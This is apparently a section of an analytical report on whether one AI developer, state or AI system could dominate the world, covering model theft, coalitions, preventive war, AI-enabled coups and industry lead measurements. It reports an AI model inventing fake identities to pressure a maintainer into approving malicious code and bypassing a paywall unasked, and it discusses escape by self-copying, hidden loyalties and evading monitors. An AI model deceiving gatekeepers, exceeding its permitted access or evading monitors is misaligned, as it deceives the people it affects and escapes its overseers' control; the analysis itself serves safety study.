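A rival that can't stop the leader's AI might copy it. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, known as weights, and whoever has the file can run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies couldn't prevent a determined state from stealing their weights. Security is rated on a scale of five levels, and a company at the highest could withstand a well-resourced state's top-priority operation. Most observers put the companies at level two or three. Reaching level four or five would take far more than a few months of quick fixes.

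A competitor can sometimes get much of the benefit without a break-in through distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. This may require only ordinary paid access. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention an argument that catching up with the best AI is easier than improving on it, because scaling up computing power and data brings diminishing returns.

A weaker developer can match the quality of the leader's AI overnight by stealing it. In Sytsma's model, this closes the quality gap but leaves the gaps in deployment and hardware unchanged. A thief with more chips than its victim is then ahead overall, while one with far fewer can't run the stolen AI at scale. The thief also needs people who can use and improve the AI, although AI may increasingly supply that expertise.

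A thief could therefore cross the takeover threshold first even if it could never have built the best AI itself. Its AI would be roughly as good as its victim's at that moment, but it would be a much less capable developer. Theft also gives more actors a chance to attempt a takeover, and one of them may be more reckless than the company that built the model.

A thief gets a copy of the model as it was on the day of the theft. Suppose a thief always obtains and runs each new model two months after the leader does. At today's pace, the thief stays close behind. If AI progresses ten times faster, those two months equal 20 months of progress at today's pace. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a two-month lag can make a single winner almost certain. Theft stops a fast leader only if the thief steals repeatedly, or steals just before the intelligence explosion and has enough chips to go through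 it alongside the leader.

### Runners-up against the leader

Rivals too weak to resist alone might succeed together. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), agrees with Rice that AIs only slightly behind the leader could hold out, partly because frustrating an attempt at domination takes less time than completing one. A breakthrough also takes time to turn into power. Scientists discovered uranium fission in 1938, but the United States didn't test an atomic bomb until 1945. Some competitors might develop their AI in secret, so the leader wouldn't know whom it had to disable.

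Wu imagines AIs and people agreeing on rules in advance and punishing any AI that breaks them. Even without rules, an AI might protect humanity from another AI just to stop that rival from growing stronger. These are plausible reasons for resistance, but Wu says little about how the resisters would organise.

Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas shows how much rivals could gain by sharing their secrets. In the earlier example, the leader had 1,100 ideas and each of its 20 rivals had 1,010, including 10 secret ones. If all 20 rivals shared their secret ideas and none overlapped, each could use 1,200, more than the leader. Eleven rivals would be enough to overtake it. But a rival that shares its secrets with 19 others also makes them easier for the leader to steal.

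The leader can also try to split the coalition. Suppose it has a strength of 100, three rivals have 40 each, and strengths add up. Together the rivals outweigh the leader 120 to 100, but if the leader bribes or frightens one of them into staying neutral, the other two have only 80. The coalition therefore needs every member. Each rival would also prefer the others to do the fighting.

A coalition may also form against the wrong actor, as when Cortés's allies helped him defeat the Aztecs, the strongest power they knew. If actors usually combine against whoever they fear most, they may oppose the actor with the best AI and accept one with the third-best AI as a harmless ally. The less capable actor could then use the coalition to defeat the leader and take its place.

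### Attacking before it is too late

A rival that expects all its defences to fail has a reason to attack early. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this to the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence. That argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want to survive. But if both assumptions are true, China and Russia have a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeds.

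Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what was at stake, which contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for a project of the necessary size. Or rivals might hold off because they thought they could win the race themselves, but then the contest would be close and the United States could lose it. A leader is in more danger when its claim that it is about to dominate the world is more convincing.

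Suppose a rival values its independence at 100 and both domination and nuclear war at 0. Attacking the leader's data centres has a 20% chance of causing nuclear war. If there is no war, the attack has a 60% chance of ending the leader's project for good, and otherwise changes nothing. If the rival thinks the leader has a 20% chance of dominating it, waiting is worth 80 and attacking about 74, so it should wait. At a 50% chance of domination, waiting is worth 50 and attacking 64, so it should attack. Attacking becomes the better choice once the rival puts the chance of domination above about 29%. All these chances are the rival's own estimates, which may be wrong.

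Rendall and colleagues count war as one of three risks of an AI race, along with falling behind a rival and losing control of the AI. But they give reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, or doubt that an attack would end the other side's programme. It is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over something that seems as harmless as computing. They might be more willing if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, as the United States did risk nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. An AI race could also turn the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

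An early attack may help someone who took no part in it. If the United States and China wrecked each other's data centres, the owner of the third-best AI could end up with the best.

Katzke and Futerman think states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only because they expected others to. In that case, a reliable way to check that nobody was building superintelligence would remove the main reason to race, and with it the reason to attack. Such checks would help little if a state would race regardless of what others did.

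### Companies and AI systems

All these checks can restrain a state. It has cities that others can threaten, data centres in known places, secrets to steal, and neighbours who may unite against it.

A company is weaker than a state in most respects. It has no second-strike capability, and the government of the country where it operates can seize its computers or arrest its managers. Other countries that felt threatened would probably hold that government responsible, which gives it a strong reason to step in first. The company must also defend its model against foreign spies, usually with fewer resources. It would escape much of this weakness if it gained control of its government, since it would then have an army and perhaps a nuclear arsenal to protect it.

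An AI acting on its own has no cities to lose to nuclear retaliation. People could threaten the power stations and chip factories it relies on, but destroying those would also ruin the people making the threat. If the AI attacked with a disease, people might not know whom to retaliate against. Nuclear weapons would restrain it mainly by threatening the people who keep its computers running, for as long as it needed them.

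Sabotage works best while the AI is still in one place. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an escaped AI might copy itself to data centres in many countries and pay for them by stealing money online, as North Korea already does. People would then have to find and delete every copy. Theft of models limits a company's lead, but the demand for stolen models could also help the AI spread. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

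An AI might also work through a nuclear-armed government, as the adviser in Sotala's scenario works through Google. Other countries could then retaliate only against that country's people, while its arsenal protected the AI. Fearon concedes that his case for the second strike would fail if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons.

Other AIs could be a more useful check on such a system than missiles, because they could search for its copies, repair the flaws it exploits and warn people about its persuasion. But they would need different goals from the AI they are supposed to stop, and they may not have them if they are all copies of the same model.

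## Could one developer or one AI system do it today?

Anyone trying to dominate the world with the best AI of December 2026 would face several rivals whose AI was almost as good. On an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are America's large models ahead again?") that a change of tests in late October explains part of this gap. The new version of the index has more software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version and twelfth on the new one.

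Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A model falls a day further behind every day until its developer releases a better one, so the gap depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

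Other measures mostly give a larger gap. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train for a public test, sometimes by accident when its questions end up in their data. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months.

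All these figures compare published models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a laboratory used a model internally for two months before releasing it, a competitor that seemed three months behind was five months behind, unless it had unreleased models too.

In Amodei's view, the leading American laboratories are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (full passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

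A lead of a few months is decisive only if the first AI can permanently disempower its rivals in roughly that time. Nobody has shown that any current AI could do this, however long it had. Today's gaps between developers matter mainly because they might remain or widen by the time an AI is able to disempower its rivals.

### Is the gap growing?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR found that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the current acceleration, and guessed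 that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. If so, the redacted material is part of Anthropic's lead.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away from anyone. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may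 be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

How a lead changes depends heavily on the follower's speed, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose the follower starts three months behind, measured at the old pace of progress. The leader now moves at twice that pace and the follower at 1.4 times. After a year, the leader has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower 16.8, so the gap has grown from 3 months' worth to 10.2. The follower would now need more than seven months to reach the leader's current position, compared with about two at the start. If the follower also doubled its pace, it would stay six weeks behind throughout.

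The gap in time therefore grows if AI helps the leader's research more than the follower's, which could happen because the leader can use its best models before anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A follower can pay to use the leader's public models for its own research, but not the unreleased ones.

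Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. AI improves partly through more computing power and partly through better algorithms. If each used to supply half the progress, and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must be improving three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

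Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by computing power for experiments. With the same computers, tripling progress therefore takes nine times the labour and doubling it takes four times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, as if each researcher did ten days of work in one. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff gave answers as high as 12, though METR gave these little weight.

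Cotra thinks that if better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces it, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The leader would then go through the fast takeoff that Bostrom described, with rivals a few months behind. But METR found that AI working without people couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

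Sources disagree about whether China is catching up with the United States in AI. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a possible gap of up to nine months, because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, estimated in September that the length of task open-weight models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, so open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. The later evidence suggests the gap is widening instead, but a single strong release from a Chinese laboratory could change that.

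### The best developer and the strongest actor

Even a developer with a growing lead in AI may be weaker than actors with worse models, partly because rivals can make up some of the difference with more computing power. In Cotra's formula, a laboratory whose AI makes its researchers ten times as productive does no better than one with the same number of researchers, twice as many computers for experiments, and AI that makes its researchers five times as productive.

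Anthropic rents much of its computing power from larger companies, including Amazon and Google. Amazon's best open-weight model is about six months behind Anthropic's models, but Amazon owns data centres, designs its own chips and has a huge business outside AI. In an ordinary commercial dispute, Amazon could hurt Anthropic badly by restricting its computing power, though it is also an investor in Anthropic and has good reasons not to do so. But an actor that tried to take over the world with rented computers would need the companies that own them either to help or not to notice.

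Governments have more direct power over developers, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

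*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a similar designation under another law unconstitutional, calling it retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

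So a company with arguably the best public model couldn't get its own government to accept two conditions on how the model was used. The government relied on ordinary legal powers and didn't need any AI. It also used only a small part of its power, since a supply-chain designation is much milder than seizing a company's computers.

The dispute also shows some limits on the government. Anthropic refused to drop its conditions, went to court, won one of the two cases and carried on developing AI. A government that wants the best AI for its own use has a reason not to destroy the company that makes it. But Anthropic was only trying to restrict how one customer used its product. If it had been trying to dominate the world, it would have risked far more than losing military business.

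### Control from within

Kokotajlo replied to Christiano that a company that can't defeat its government might take control of it instead. The company would need enough influence over the people who command the army to keep it from ever fighting the company. Cortés used the same approach when he ruled through a captive emperor.

Kokotajlo's version relies mostly on persuasion. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how a small group could use AI to seize a state. It starts from the fact that nobody has ever been able to take or hold a country alone. A leader needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and engineers to keep things running, and any of them can refuse. Advanced AI could do their jobs and remove that check.

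In one scenario, a head of state or another powerful official openly insists that AI in the army and the civil service obey that person above the law. The official might justify this on grounds of security or efficiency. If AI later does enough of the work, the official can ignore courts and elections, because the people who would once have resisted no longer control anything important.

A coup is much easier to keep secret if AI replaces most of the people it needs. Suppose it needs 1,000 soldiers and officials, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is about 0.004%. If loyal AI does the work of all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another. Training the AI to refuse illegal orders, or to report them, would restore the check that the soldiers and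 officials provided.

A second danger is hidden loyalty, in which someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. The company might then sell the model to ministries, banks and the armed forces. If AI does most of the work of building its successors, the model could pass this loyalty to later versions, including military ones. The courts' dispute over Anthropic centered on a milder form of this problem, since a government that uses a company's AI has to trust whoever trained it.

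The third route in the report by Davidson and his co-authors is exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. A few people in charge of the leading project could direct a vast number of AI workers to plan a coup, while everyone else had to rely on weaker models or human advisers.

These routes differ in how much they depend on having the best AI. Exclusive access depends on it heavily, and a rival laboratory a few weeks behind would reduce the advantage. Hidden loyalty depends on it only in part. A model has to be good enough for a government to buy, but the government also considers price, reliability and trust, and might prefer the second-best model because its developer accepts more of the government's terms.

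A coup that relies on AI openly loyal to a leader depends least on having the most capable AI. A president already has legal authority over an army and needs only AI that can replace the people who might refuse to obey. If today's best model can do that, a model a year behind will be able to in about a year. The president could then succeed even if several companies and countries had better AI. Davidson and his co-authors also note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, so the AI wouldn't have to replace the whole army.

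Successful plotters would control one country, which isn't the same as dominating the world. Even the United States is probably below the takeover threshold as long as Russia and China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a coup might weaken the country by driving away scientists and allies. Plotters who seized it would still gain the world's strongest armed forces and a nuclear deterrent, which is much more than they would gain by taking over a small country.

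Courts, state governments, rival agencies and competing AI companies in the plotters' own country also have some power to resist, and an AI company's employees could expose a plot. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that several parties share access to the most powerful AI, that developers and governments publish rules for how AI may be used, and that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes evaluators who already work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees. They would make a plot by the company's leaders harder to hide, though even insiders might struggle to find a loyalty that somebody has carefully trained into a model.

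### The AI and its developer

The AI itself might take control. Because it could be working against its developer, the outcome would depend less on how many chips or soldiers the developer had than on which computers, accounts and people the AI could reach.

An AI starts with whatever access its developer and users give it. At a leading laboratory, models write code, run experiments and help train later models, so a model with its own goals would already be inside one of the best-equipped AI projects in the world. It wouldn't have to rent data centres or recruit researchers. But it would need to use the laboratory's resources without its developer noticing, and the developer could switch it off.

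In some recent incidents, AI systems have gone beyond what people asked of them. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It used them to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to approve malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. In another case, Claude got round a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia for an internal statistics project, although nobody had asked it to. In both cases, Claude seems to have been pursuing a task from its developers or testers, not a plan of its own. But the GitHub case shows that an AI may try to gain access by deceiving the people who control that access.

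Monitoring makes this harder, but it has gaps. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the July version. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

A closely monitored model may have less chance of taking control than a weaker one that people trust and watch less closely. Suppose the stronger model would gain control of a vital system in 60% of attempts if nobody intervened, but its monitors would stop 90% of attempts. Its overall chance of success would be 6%. If the weaker model would succeed in 20% of attempts without intervention, and its monitors would stop 25% of them, its overall chance would be 15%.

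The comparison assumes the stronger model is no better than the weaker one at evading its monitors. If it could reduce the monitors' success rate from 90% to 70%, its chance would rise to 18%, and it would be ahead again. Differences in trust can outweigh differences in ability when the monitoring is good, or when the two models are about equally good at evading it.

Developers are likely to watch their newest and strongest models most carefully, because they understand those least. Older models may have passed many tests, run for months without trouble and gained access to things that nobody would yet give to their successors. An organisation might also trust a cheap open-weight model because it runs on the organisation's own computers, where the developer can't see what it does. The organisation then has to do all the monitoring itself, and many won't.

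Anthropic's new waiting period could have a similar effect. Lotz reports that when a new model advances the frontier, the company will experiment with waiting 14 days before using it for research into better models. Meanwhile, an older model would presumably keep helping with that research, so the AI with the most influence over the next generation wouldn't be the company's most capable one. The wait would give people time to examine the new model, but it would offer little protection if the older model was the problem.

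A weaker model would still need enough skill to turn its access into lasting control. An assistant that could change payments in a bank might steal a large sum once and lose its access the next day. The adviser in Sotala's scenario keeps its influence because Google keeps following its advice. It is doubtful that any AI today has both the ability and the goals to do this. Since AI can't yet handle the most important parts of model training without people, it probably couldn't manage something as long and unfamiliar as a takeover.

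### Leaders that hold back

The best developer may also give up some of its lead on purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that companies must improve AI more slowly. The second essay, in November, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to better secure its model weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

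Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are only a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it matters much less. The group's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic will continue its research during those six weeks, so it can start the training run in January with better methods than it had in November.

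The choice of estimate can change who is first. A leader that is a month ahead falls two weeks behind if it loses six weeks, but stays almost four weeks ahead if it loses three days. The forecasters' estimate seems more relevant to the order of the race, because a rival overtakes the leader by having more capable AI, not by starting a training run earlier. But if the model overestimates how well research can continue without a new pretraining run, Anthropic could lose more time.

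Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be using the delay for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third listed other sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work.

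When several leading developers hold back, their ranking relative to each other changes less than when only one does. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. If Anthropic and OpenAI lose similar amounts of time, neither overtakes the other, but both lose ground to Google and to Chinese companies.

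The AI Futures Project expects that a waiting period before new models help with research will slow progress more than the delay in pretraining will. It estimates that if Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later than otherwise, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The group thinks this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

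If one company alone waited that long, a rival two months behind could easily overtake it. A law that bound all American companies would slow them together, so their order would probably stay the same. It wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so whether the United States stayed ahead would depend on the size of its lead, and estimates differ. American companies could lose five months and still be ahead if their lead is 6 to 12 months, but they could be overtaken if it is 93 days, as Raschka's comparison suggests.

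Slower American progress might also slow Chinese companies that learn from American models. They would have less to distil, and better security would make theft harder. If followers depend heavily on the leader, a pause would therefore narrow the gap by less than the length of the pause.

Anthropic has also paused some launches, which limits what the public and competitors can do with its newest models but doesn't hold back development. If the company keeps using those models itself, the pause doesn't make it any less able to dominate. It could even widen the company's private lead, since competitors can't use or copy a model they never see. A launch pause may be a sensible way to prevent misuse by customers, but it increases the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

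Amodei also has a reason for wanting to stay in front. The second essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company with good safety practices pressures others to adopt them, for example because talented people prefer to work there. Amodei says this works better for the leading company but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei partly admits. A company that accepted this argument could slow down further, but the new leader might be less careful.

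Lifland argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, neither an American company nor the US government could slow down alone for that long and expect to stay ahead. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei also wants cooperation with China but thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.
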